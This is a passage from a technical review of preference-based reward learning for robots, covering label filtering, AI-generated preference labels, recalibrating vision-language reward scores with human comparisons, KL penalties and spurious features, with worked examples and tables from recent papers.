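### When both models make the same mistake

RIME's filter works well on random errors, the kind it was designed for. When Cheng and colleagues randomly flipped 30 per cent of a scripted teacher's labels, a robot trained with the filter pressed a button successfully 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for PEBBLE without the filter. Random errors contradict one another, so the reward model learns the pattern in the correct labels, which makes the wrong ones easier to detect.

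A consistent bias doesn't stand out in this way. Suppose LIV always labels the straight approach as better, but the user prefers the curve. ROVED's first 250 labels come after 6,000 steps of random and exploratory movement, when few segments would show the spoon approaching the mouth. The reward model may therefore start by rating the two paths equally. It gives "straight" a probability of 0.5, and the program keeps LIV's label. After training on many such labels, the reward model gives "straight" a probability of 0.9, and the divergence falls to 0.11. Because the two models now agree, the program never asks the user about the curve.

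The process can also help the user. If enough early answers favour the curve, the reward model's predictions begin to disagree with the labels for the straight path, so the program sends the user more of those labels to check and later flips some. The filter tends to strengthen whichever preference the reward model learns first. Cheng and colleagues warn that the errors of such filters accumulate, and they first train the reward model on the exploration reward. That may help the filter work from the beginning, but it gives the reward model no information about the user.

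An experiment with PrefVLM supports this concern. When Ghosh and colleagues filtered the AI's labels without human feedback, the robot did not improve much. They concluded that the reward model had learned from the AI's mistakes and that filtering then amplified them.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME's filter more directly by choosing which labels to make wrong. The table shows the robot's final return (higher is better) on three simulated movement tasks when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong.

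| Where the wrong labels were | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs on which the reward model was undecided | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs on which the reward model already favoured the wrong answer | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Both kinds of targeted error did more damage than random errors on the cheetah and the four-legged robot, as one would expect if the filter let them through, but less on the walker. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the standard deviation was often above 100, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the filter's success against random errors doesn't guarantee success against structured ones. RIME was the only one of the four algorithms with an explicit filter, yet in 94 per cent of the cheetah tests it wasn't the best.

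The mistakes of real AI teachers also follow a pattern. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model label images of a pole balancing on a cart, and 46 per cent of its labels were wrong. The robot still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where a wrong choice did little harm to the reward for this task.

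One remedy is to ask about a few pairs chosen at random from all the pairs, including those on which the AI and the reward model agree. Suppose the curve determines the user's choice in one pair out of five, and the AI gets all of those pairs wrong. The probability that 20 random questions include at least one of them is $1-0.8^{20}$, or about 99 per cent. ROVED could ask 20 such questions by reserving four of the 32 in each of five batches for random pairs. Judging by the test with random selection, the questions would then be slightly less useful for learning the task, but they could reveal a bias that the filter's questions would miss. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a more targeted method that directs questions to features the robot was poorly taught.

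### When flipping erases a minority preference

ROVED flips only the AI's labels, so it doesn't reverse a user's own answers. RIME applies its filter to every label, including those from people, and Cheng and colleagues hope it will allow robots to learn from crowd-sourced answers. With many users, the filter can reverse honest answers from a minority, and so can Crowd-PrefRL's negative weights.

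Suppose that, among many other comparisons, 15 people compare a straight path with a curved one. Eleven prefer the straight path and four prefer the curve. The best-fitting reward model gives the straight path a 0.73 probability of being preferred, so labels for the straight path have a divergence of 0.31 and labels for the curve have a divergence of 1.32. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the margin early in training is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is enough to keep both kinds of label.

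Later the margin shrinks to 0.4. If the largest loss among the trusted labels is 0.7, the threshold is now about 1.1, and the program stops training on the labels from the four people who prefer the curve. Only labels favoring the straight path remain, so the reward model gives that path a higher and higher probability. Once the curve's probability falls below one in a thousand, the program flips the four people's labels to favor the straight path.

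Flipping helps when errors are random. In the button-pressing experiment, where 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, RIME's success rate fell from 80 to 51 per cent without flipping. Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics teach a simulated hopper to do backflips. The hopper learned to do several in a row from 100 of their labels, and RIME did much better than PEBBLE. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, and the experimenters counted all of these as errors. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have come from students with a different idea of a good backflip.

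### Checking the AI against human answers

The alternative is to look for pairs on which the AI disagrees with a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) did this for reward models that score chatbot answers. Its results concern text, not robots, but it directly measured how much human guidance improves AI labels.

People first verified a set of labels, and the program tested its reward model on them. For each label the reward model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified collection. It also retrieved a few when the reward model was right but unsure, such as three pairs when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.73. A group of language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. This can uncover a bias that all the AI models share, as long as the human labels contradict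 it.

Liu and colleagues then relabelled the human-verified pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

On subjective questions, human curation raised agreement by 14 percentage points, and retrieved examples added another 7. With both, the AI matched the original labels more often than people working without AI tools did.

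The project also tested using reward models to flip labels automatically. People agreed with 57 per cent of the flips made by one older model and 61 per cent of those made by another, not much better than chance, and combining the two didn't help. They agreed with 92 per cent of the flips made by a pair of models trained with human guidance. After eight rounds, flipping raised the final reward model's average benchmark score from 79 to 83 with human guidance, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without it.

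These numbers are weaker evidence about individual taste than the word "subjective" suggests, because annotators followed written guidelines for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. The 84 per cent therefore measures agreement with a shared standard, and someone with unusual tastes might agree with the labels much less often.

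If this method were used for one person's robot, the verified labels would have to come from that person, and some of their answers would have to be kept out of training to test the reward model. ROVED trains on all of its first 250 labels and collects them before the robot can do the task. With a feeding arm, it would be better to save some questions until the arm can bring the spoon to the mouth in several ways, because only then can the user's answers show which way they prefer.

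## Can a small set of human comparisons recalibrate a vision-language reward model?

ROVED needed at least 1,000 oracle labels for each task. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 100 human comparisons in total for three tasks. A vision-language model proposes several sets of scores for each robot video, and the method uses the comparisons to choose which set to keep. A humanoid robot trained with these scores went from 53 to 96 per cent success on its hardest task. But Chen and colleagues never ran the system without the comparisons, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the comparisons.

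The robot's policy started from Gemini Robotics On-Device, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as a foundation model for two-armed robots that runs on the robot itself. Outside researchers can't see or change its parameters. They submit training examples and get a tuned policy back, so any human feedback has to reach the policy as examples.

### Selecting among the AI's own scores

The robot, a Unitree G1, had to pack an object into a box, insert a bottle into a cup carrier, and pass a plate from one hand to the other. Chen and colleagues first tuned the policy on two hours of demonstrations per task that operators gave by remote control. They then pooled recordings of whole attempts, called rollouts, from the operators and this first policy. One expert watched 100 pairs of rollouts side by side from three camera views and picked the rollout in each pair that did the task better, with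 cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts.

GPT-5.5 scored frames from each rollout between 0 and 100. Its prompt included a rubric with a score for each milestone and a list of failures that set a frame's score to zero. People specified the rubric and the list for each task, so the 100 comparisons weren't the only human guidance. The frames came in shuffled order so that the model couldn't simply raise the score as time passed. The program ran the prompt 12 times per rollout with random sampling, which produced 12 different sequences of scores.

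It then kept one sequence for each rollout, choosing them so that the total scores agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. Suppose the feeding arm has made one curved approach and one straight one, the expert prefers the curve, and the AI has proposed three sequences for each:

| Candidate | Curved approach | Total | Straight approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 20, 50, 90 | 160 | 0, 40, 70, 100 | 210 |
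| 2 | 0, 30, 60, 100 | 190 | 0, 30, 60, 90 | 180 |
| 3 | 0, 20, 40, 80 | 140 | 0, 30, 50, 70 | 150 |

On average, the AI favours the straight approach by 180 to 163. Three of the nine combinations agree with the expert: 160 against 150, 190 against 180, and 190 against 150. The program can keep any of these three, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

In all three combinations, the curve's lead comes entirely from the last two frames, when the spoon is nearly at the mouth. A reward model trained on these scores might learn only about how the spoon looks when it arrives, not about the path it took.

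Selection only works on rollouts that a person has compared, and the robot will produce hundreds more. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to reproduce the selected scores, a step called distillation. They trained one model for all three tasks on about 200 rollouts, using 32 frames from each. The trained model then scored every new rollout without GPT-5.5 or the expert.

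### How much 100 comparisons can settle

With 100 pairs drawn from about 200 rollouts, nearly every rollout appears in only one pair. The program can choose among 12 × 12 = 144 combinations for that pair, and one that agrees with the expert is enough. Suppose GPT-5.5's totals were just random numbers. Selection would fail only if all 12 totals for the preferred rollout were lower than all 12 for the other, which has a probability of

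$$\frac{1}{\binom{24}{12}} = \frac{1}{2{,}704{,}156}$$

The program could match all 100 of the expert's choices using scores that contain no information about quality, so agreement on these pairs is not evidence that the reward is well calibrated. Showing good calibration would require testing the distilled model on pairs it hadn't learned from, and Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

A real model's 12 answers will resemble one another more than random numbers do. If they all rank a pair correctly, every combination already agrees with the expert's choice, which then adds almost nothing, and if they all rank it wrongly, no combination agrees. The comparisons therefore make a difference only when the AI's ranking varies from one answer to the next. The same 100 comparisons would constrain the scores more tightly if they covered fewer rollouts. With 20 rollouts, each would appear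 in ten pairs on average, and its sequence would have to fit all ten choices. However, the smaller model would then have less to learn from.

### From scores to a new policy

The policy outputs movement in chunks of 1.6 seconds. To turn the reward into training examples, the program marks each chunk as good or bad compared with chunks that began in similar situations:

1. It takes the camera image from the start of the chunk and finds the most similar image in every other rollout. If the match is close enough, the movement that followed it joins a comparison set.
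2. It adds up the rewards over the next 1.8 seconds for the chunk and for each member of the set, with a discount for later moments.
3. It tags the chunk "positive" if its total falls in the top 30 per cent of the set, and "negative" otherwise. Every chunk from a human demonstration counts as positive.
4. Google's service tunes the original model again on the demonstrations and all the tagged rollouts so far.

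When the robot runs, its instructions always include the "positive" tag, so the policy produces movements it has learned to associate with that tag.

Suppose a plate has started to slip. Most attempts from there go badly, so a modest recovery gets a positive tag. The same total reward might get a negative tag if the robot had started with a firm grip. Comparing attempts from similar starting points also cancels some errors in the reward. If the reward model gave every frame 20 points too many, the tags wouldn't change. But about 30 per cent of chunks will be tagged positive, however poor they all are. For example, if the feeding arm has only approached in a straight line, the program will tag the best straight approaches as good.

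Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of the method, with 100 trials per task in each round. They also applied it to π0.5, an open model.

| Task | Gemini, demonstrations only | Gemini, after two rounds | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box packing | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Cup insertion | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Plate handover | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

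The paper elsewhere reports 46 per cent for π0.5 on both cup insertion and plate handover, so its results are uncertain. Gemini also learned behaviour that wasn't in the demonstrations, such as retrying after a failed insertion. When Chen and colleagues kept only the top 30 per cent of whole rollouts and dropped the tags, Gemini did about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84 per cent on plate handover. Nearly half of the first policy's attempts at plate handover failed, but the chunk method could still use the good parts of those attempts.

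The trials used a small number of fixed starting layouts: six for the box, ten for the cup and five for the plate. The 100 plate trials were about 20 attempts at each of five layouts, and the robot had already trained on its earlier attempts at the same five, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the test. Google DeepMind now has a newer model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, which may perform better from the start, leaving less for a method like this to improve.

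### How much of the gain came from the person?

*CLIFT* does not compare the selected scores with GPT-5.5's unselected ones in its main text or appendices. Any improvement could also have come from the robot's hundreds of additional practice attempts or its new way to learn from failures, and the rubric alone may have made GPT-5.5's scores good enough. A simple control would be to pick one of the 12 sequences at random and keep everything else the same. Another would be to tag chunks using only whether the attempt succeeded, which the experimenters already recorded for every trial.

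The nearest evidence comes from Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) in *Position*, from which CLIFT takes its selection step. They found that AI reward models give failed behaviour too much credit, and tried to correct one by putting examples of failure in its prompt. They asked GPT-5 for ten score sequences for each pair of real-robot videos and kept the scores whose order matched a human evaluator's preference. They then used the scores for the worse video as an example of how to mark a failure.

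The examples improved the model's agreement with human rankings by about 10 per cent even on the hardest tasks, pouring and using tools. Without them, its ranking on tool use was only modestly better than chance. Written descriptions of common failures, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little difference on their own. Adding videos of those failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent, but only on simple tasks such as picking up an object.

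These results make it plausible that human-selected scores improve a reward model. But Tian and colleagues didn't test unselected scores as examples, so the benefit might come from showing the model any frame-by-frame scoring of a failure. They measured rankings but didn't train a robot on the improved rewards.

### What selection leaves out

The program can only keep scores the AI has proposed. If the straight approach's three totals had been 210, 200 and 195, no combination would agree with the expert, and every choice would train the smaller model to favour the straight path. Ordinary preference learning doesn't have this limit, because the Bradley-Terry loss raises the reward for the curve however an AI scores it, provided the reward model's inputs record the path.

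GPT-5.5's candidates are especially likely to leave out preferences about motion, because the prompt told GPT-5.5 to ignore the order of the frames and judge each one by itself. A still frame can show that the spoon is off to one side, but not that it is slowing down. The expert watched moving video and took smoothness into account, while the candidates could reflect smoothness only indirectly. For a user who wants a curved path, changing the rubric might work better, for instance by giving points for frames in which the spoon stays to one side until it is close to the mouth. The candidates would then include the preference before anyone selects among them.

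Chen and colleagues trained the reward model once and used it in both rounds. Its training data came from attempts by the operators and the first policy, but it was later used to score a much more skilled robot. The rising success rates suggest that the scores remained useful, but no one checked whether the expert still agreed with them. ROVED, by contrast, keeps collecting labels as the robot improves. If a CLIFT user's preferences changed, someone would have to collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model, tag all the stored rollouts again and resubmit them.

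The comparisons also express one expert's standard of good work. Nearly everyone wants clean grasps and safe contacts, and the main results count only task success, so they don't show how well the robot met even the expert's own standard. Two users with different tastes would need separate comparisons and reward models. The demonstrations could also conflict with a user's preferences, because they always carry a positive tag. If the operators brought the spoon in straight, hours of demonstrations would train the policy to treat a straight approach as good.

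### Keeping the old skill

Keeping a policy close to its demonstrations can be useful even when a user wants something different, because a reward learned from comparisons may cover only the new preference and leave out the task. The feeding arm could then learn to follow the preferred curve but spill the food.

An earlier project with the same lead author dealt with this problem directly. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, started with a diffusion policy, which produces a series of movements by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The policy had learned its task from demonstrations. A person then compared 1,024 pairs of single moments, a reward model learned from the answers, and reinforcement learning tuned the policy to maximise

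$$\text{average reward} - \alpha\, D(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{original policy})$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the original's, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign, but a penalty has to be subtracted.) The exact divergence is hard to compute for a diffusion policy, so FDPP adds up the divergences at each noise-removal step. This sum is never smaller than the exact divergence.

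With this objective, the best new policy multiplies the original frequency of each behaviour by $e^{\text{reward}/\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the arm originally brings the spoon in straight 89 per cent of the time, on a curve 10 per cent, and on a curve that spills the food 1 per cent. The reward is 1 for any curve and 0 for a straight path. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, both kinds of curve become about 148 times as common relative to the straight path:

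| Behaviour | Original policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, no spill | 89% | 5% |
| Curved, no spill | 10% | 86% |
| Curved, spills | 1% | 9% |

Clean curves are still ten times as common as spills, because both earn the same reward and the penalty preserves their original ratio. Without the penalty, nothing would favour the clean curve. A very small penalty, such as $\alpha$ = 0.02, isn't much better. If spilling let the spoon curve slightly more, for a reward of 1.1, about 94 per cent of approaches would spill. Even at 0.2, the arm loses some skill, because spills were already more common among curved approaches than straight ones.

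FDPP's simulated experiments tested three preferences:

| Preference | Before | After | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a marked area while pushing a block | 0% of attempts | 100% | 98% → 90% |
| Stack two blocks with their centres close together | 3.9 cm apart | 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Stack two blocks at the same angle | 33° apart | 21° | 88% → 96% |

(The paper's text describes the first row as attempts that entered the area, which must be backwards.) The two stacking preferences also make a stack more stable, so following them helped with the task, but staying out of the marked area forced the robot to detour. The average attempt went from 58 steps to 120, and the success rate fell.

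With little or no penalty, success at pushing the block dropped sharply, because the policy optimised the new reward at the expense of the original task. With a large penalty, the robot hardly changed its behaviour. The effect on stacking was less regular, and Chen and colleagues had to find a suitable penalty weight by trial and error. For a household robot, someone therefore has to test the old skill each time a user's preference is added. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a penalty of this kind limits drift but can't guarantee that the policy keeps its earlier skills.

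CLIFT's stated objective includes the same penalty, but Google's service doesn't expose the probabilities needed to compute it. CLIFT instead relies on mixing the demonstrations into every round and restarting from the original model.

The penalty may matter less if the reward already covers the task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tuned a navigation policy without one, using a reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. Updating about 7 per cent of the model's parameters raised success in unfamiliar homes from 52 to 59 per cent, while updating all of them brought no gain. The paper credits part of the improvement to dropping the penalty, but it reports no test with the penalty.

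Newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preferred and rejected behaviour. In *RoDiF* (2026), ten pairs were enough to make a robot push a block in the preferred way 76 per cent of the time, and task success rose slightly across the experiments. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), Moletta, Welle and Kragic taught a physical robot different ways to fold clothes, using the original policy as a reference. Their method followed the preferred folds better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but each preference required 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold and 60 of the rejected one, which is far more work for a user than choosing between videos.

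## What if the user cares about something the reward does not measure?

A robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner wants it to keep the cup away from the laptop. If the reward model's inputs include the cup's distance from a wooden bowl but not from the laptop, correcting more labels won't produce the right behaviour. No reward built from those inputs can distinguish paths that avoid the laptop from paths that don't.

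Three comparisons are enough to show the problem. In the first two, the bowl stands next to the laptop. Before the third, someone moves it to the other side of the desk. The owner always chooses the path that stays further from the laptop:

| Comparison | Chosen path: from laptop | Chosen path: from bowl | Rejected path: from laptop | Rejected path: from bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cm | 30 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
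| 2 | 40 cm | 40 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 | 30 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |

A reward that measures only distance from the bowl can fit the first two labels by favouring paths farther from the bowl, but it gets the third wrong. If it favours paths nearer the bowl, it gets only the third right. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when an extra 20 cm from the bowl adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the reward. The owner's choice then has a probability of 0.67 in the first two comparisons and 0.33 in the third. Thousands more labels in the same proportions would produce the same reward, and relabelling can't help because the labels are already correct.

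If the owner had stopped after two comparisons, nobody would have noticed the failure, because the reward would have fit every label. The robot would then have carried coffee over the laptop once the bowl was somewhere else. Distance from the bowl is a spurious feature here because it correlates with what the owner cares about only by coincidence.

Adding the distance from the laptop as an input makes it possible to learn the right reward but doesn't guarantee it. Call the weight on laptop distance $a$ and the weight on bowl distance $b$. The first two labels require only that $a + b > 0$, which is true even if the robot avoids the bowl and ignores the laptop. If both weights start at zero, training on these labels raises them equally, so the two paths in the third comparison get the same score. The third label adds the condition $a - b > 0$, which requires the laptop to count for more than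 the bowl.

A reward model that reads camera images usually has the input it needs, since the laptop is in the picture, but it can also fit many more spurious features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, the reward model can fit all the labels using colour alone. It may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

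### Editing the list of features

PrefCLM can respond to a comment by adding a criterion to its scoring code. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a system called FLEX that can also broaden and remove criteria. The reward in FLEX is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from the laptop. When the user types a correction, GPT-4o can edit the list of features in three ways:

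1. **Add:** The model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalise:** It infers the purpose of the correction and broadens any feature that serves the same purpose. Distance from the laptop might become distance from anything electronic.
3. **Mask:** It considers each feature in turn and removes those the task doesn't need.

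The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations rather than preference labels. Like PrefCLM's functions, the new code can use only recorded data, which here means each object's position and a list of its properties. If nobody has listed the phone as electronic, the broader feature won't apply to it.

One test sequence shows why a system needs all three edits. At first the user sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. When the bowl and the laptop overlap, one feature pulls the arm towards them and the other pushes it away, until the user says to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone overlaps the laptop. The reward still measures only the laptop, but the robot avoids both, so the user sees nothing to correct. The user can see the problem once the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee too close to the phone.

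A system that can only add features would keep the one for the bowl. In a simple simulated task that called for all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). A system that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and could only remove features scored 0.83, and one that asked GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list in one step scored 0.78. In longer sequences with a simulated arm, these three alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated, because they collected spurious features and failed to broaden old ones.

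When the experimenters tested each type of edit separately, GPT-4o made the wrong decision in 8.6 per cent of trials for adding, 5.7 per cent for generalising and 3.8 per cent for masking. If these errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections would contain at least one error. The user has to notice the error from the robot's behaviour, and can't do so while the phone is on top of the laptop.

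Twelve people then tried FLEX and the two systems limited to adding or removing features. With each system, they watched the robot's current path next to a goal path and typed five corrections to make the robot's path match the goal. The experimenters had chosen the preference in advance, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee, and later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the other two systems again got worse as spurious features built up.

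Participants rated FLEX significantly higher on performance, understanding of their intent, and leaving other behaviour alone than they rated the system that only added features. Compared with the system that only removed features, they rated FLEX significantly higher only on understanding.

In FLEX, the user corrects an AI's guess about what matters, and the AI responds to each correction with another guess. "Don't spill on my laptop" may mean that the user wants to protect all electronics, or that they have an important file open on that laptop. FLEX relies on the model's common sense, which its developers acknowledge works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores how much a feature matters. If the user says to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX checks that the laptop is on its list of features but doesn't give that feature more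 weight.

### Asking about a feature the user neglected

Sometimes the reward measures the distance from the laptop, but the user's teaching contains little information about whether they care about that distance. Suppose someone guides a robot arm across the desk several times while concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time, either because the person doesn't care about the laptop or because they are too busy with the mug.

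Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this ambiguity with a model in which the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of a feature along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the term disappears whatever $\theta_i$ is, so more demonstrations of the same kind would never show whether the person cares about the laptop.

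The program looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It learns how much variation to expect by studying simulated demonstrators, who pay attention to some features and ignore others. The robot then tells the user which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

In simulation, GPT-5.2 chose which features to ask the user about by judging whether a "typical human" would consider each one necessary for the task. The program dropped the rest. This spares the user questions about every fork and apple on the desk. But it can also remove an unusual preference before the robot can ask about it, and the user can't correct the model's guess because they never see it.

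In the user study, 12 people guided a physical robot arm by hand. When asking for a demonstration, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The experimenters always supplied the correct feature, so the study didn't test the detection method or the language model's filter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its attempt.

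Most of this small advantage came from the program treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the laptop once the robot had named it. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

Naming a feature also does not specify what the robot needs to learn about it. Some participants showed the arm passing the laptop at a safe working distance, while others kept it as far away as possible. The spread of laptop distances was more than twice as large as without guidance.

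#### From demonstrations to comparisons

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use comparisons instead of extra demonstrations, so the user no longer has to perform the movement they struggled with. The program first sorts the features into those the user taught well, those they neglected and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. The most informative pairs of paths then tend to differ in a neglected feature.

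A language model again supplies part of this starting belief. GPT-5.2 votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant, and the more votes against a feature, the more firmly the program holds that feature's weight near zero. In principle, a user's answers could correct a wrong vote. But if the robot also tells the user which feature to focus on, the program counts the answers as evidence about that feature alone, so they can't correct a wrong vote on any other feature.

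In simulation, the corrected starting belief achieved a 13 per cent better reward than the standard method after five comparisons, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 31 per cent, after four comparisons.

A two-by-two study with twelve participants tested the new starting belief and a sentence naming the neglected feature, separately and together. Each participant made ten comparisons for each of two tasks in all four conditions. A simulated teacher provided the initial demonstrations, and the program used the true grouping of features instead of the language model's. Both changes significantly improved reward recovery, and each helped more when combined with the other.

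In simulations with a single neglected feature, focusing on that feature improved the reward during the first few comparisons and then made it worse. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to balance it against keeping the mug upright. Some participants also found this balance difficult. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the objectives without help.

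### Changing the scene

Even a well-chosen pair of paths may not help if the bowl is next to the laptop. A robot avoiding the bowl would take nearly the same path as one avoiding the laptop, so the user's choice couldn't distinguish between the two rewards. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by designing the scene as well as the paths.

The program draws several sets of weights from its current belief about the reward and plans the best path for each. It finds the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative, then repeats this in other simulated scenes with the objects moved. Suppose "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the bowl" are equally likely under its current belief. If the objects are side by side, both rewards predict the same answer, so the comparison provides 0 bits of information. If they are on opposite sides of the desk, the rewards predict opposite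 answers, and a perfectly consistent user's choice provides 1 bit, enough to identify the right reward of the two.

CRED has no AI teacher. People define the features and answer every comparison. The method can learn from their answers that the laptop matters more than the bowl, but it can't add laptop distance as a feature if they left it out.

In the user study, 25 people answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. On the tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 when the program chose from random paths in random scenes, and 0.51 when it generated paths from its current best estimate of the reward. On a delivery task with different types of road surface, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random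 paths and scenes on the tabletop task.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the user change the scene instead of the robot's motion. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop is as ambiguous as a push in QuickLAP, because it also moves the arm away from anything beside the laptop. The paper's system, FERRET, replays the same motion while the user moves objects in a virtual scene until that motion is acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the objects the user moved can explain the improvement.

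FERRET learns a cost function that should fall steadily during each edit. One version describes every object by its position relative to the robot's gripper. Moving the laptop 20 cm to the left is then equivalent to moving the gripper 20 cm to the right, so the same model can learn from both kinds of correction.

In the main test, a harmless cup sat next to the laptop. When the corrections moved the robot, every version of the model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, the version given relative positions learned a cost function close to the true one. Two versions that had to infer the relationships between objects learned to avoid too wide an area.

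FERRET doesn't use a language model either. People enter each object's type and attributes, such as whether a cup is open, so they can teach a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and haven't yet run a user study. They intend scene edits to complement corrections of the robot's motion, because people can't teach a feeding arm to slow down by moving objects around.

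### Letting people name what they compare

A robot that plates toast might pick it up with its gripper in one recording, and use a spatula but drop the toast in another. Someone choosing the better attempt overall must weigh hygiene against success, and the label won't show how they did it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, people name their own criteria and give a separate label for each.

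For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of recordings and gave 1,477 labels under 41 names, or about five labels per pair. Each label took roughly half as long as an ordinary overall preference, because the annotator watched the two recordings only once for all five. Labeling a pair therefore took about two and a half times as long as giving one overall preference, so the method saves time only if the extra labels are useful.

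Named criteria seem useful. On four physical tasks, robots trained with them performed 38 percentage points better on average than those trained with the next-best method. The benefit was less clear in a simulated task of rearranging objects, where the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time with named criteria and 79 per cent with the same number of overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error.

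The policy also takes a target score for each criterion as an input, so a user can request a different balance without retraining. In one simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers asked for both the right peg and high speed, the robot placed the nut there quickly. However, the policy accepts only the criteria it was trained on, so adding a new one requires more training.

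People supply both the criteria and the labels here, with no AI teacher. The reward model builds on a pretrained vision-language model, which helps it treat "speed" and "fast" as similar requests. However, the reward model can only score features visible in the recordings.

#### Giving a reason for a choice

A person can also make one overall choice and explain it. In the method that Hwang and colleagues propose for the red and blue boxes, the user might add "because it picks up the large box". A language model converts this reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, that represents its meaning. The reward model represents each recording by a similar list, $\phi$, and the program extracts the part of $\phi$ that points in the same direction as the reason:

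$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training then pushes the model to explain the choice with this part alone. Suppose $\phi$ lists size and then redness, so it is (1, 1) for the large red box and (0, 0) for the small blue one. If $\psi$ is (1, 0), the extracted parts are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so colour can't account for the preference. In tests where spurious features no longer matched the right answer, the method's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the alternatives. The user provides the preference and the reason, and the language model interprets the reason.

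*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler approach for a simulated off-road robot. People answered 350 comparisons and tagged each choice with reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward network learned to predict the tags as well as the choices. Three annotators then chose between paths from different policies without knowing which policy produced which path. The table shows how often they preferred the policies trained with each reward, at two weights for the learned reward relative to the ordinary task reward.

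| What the reward model trained on | Setting of 0.1 | Setting of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or uneven rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

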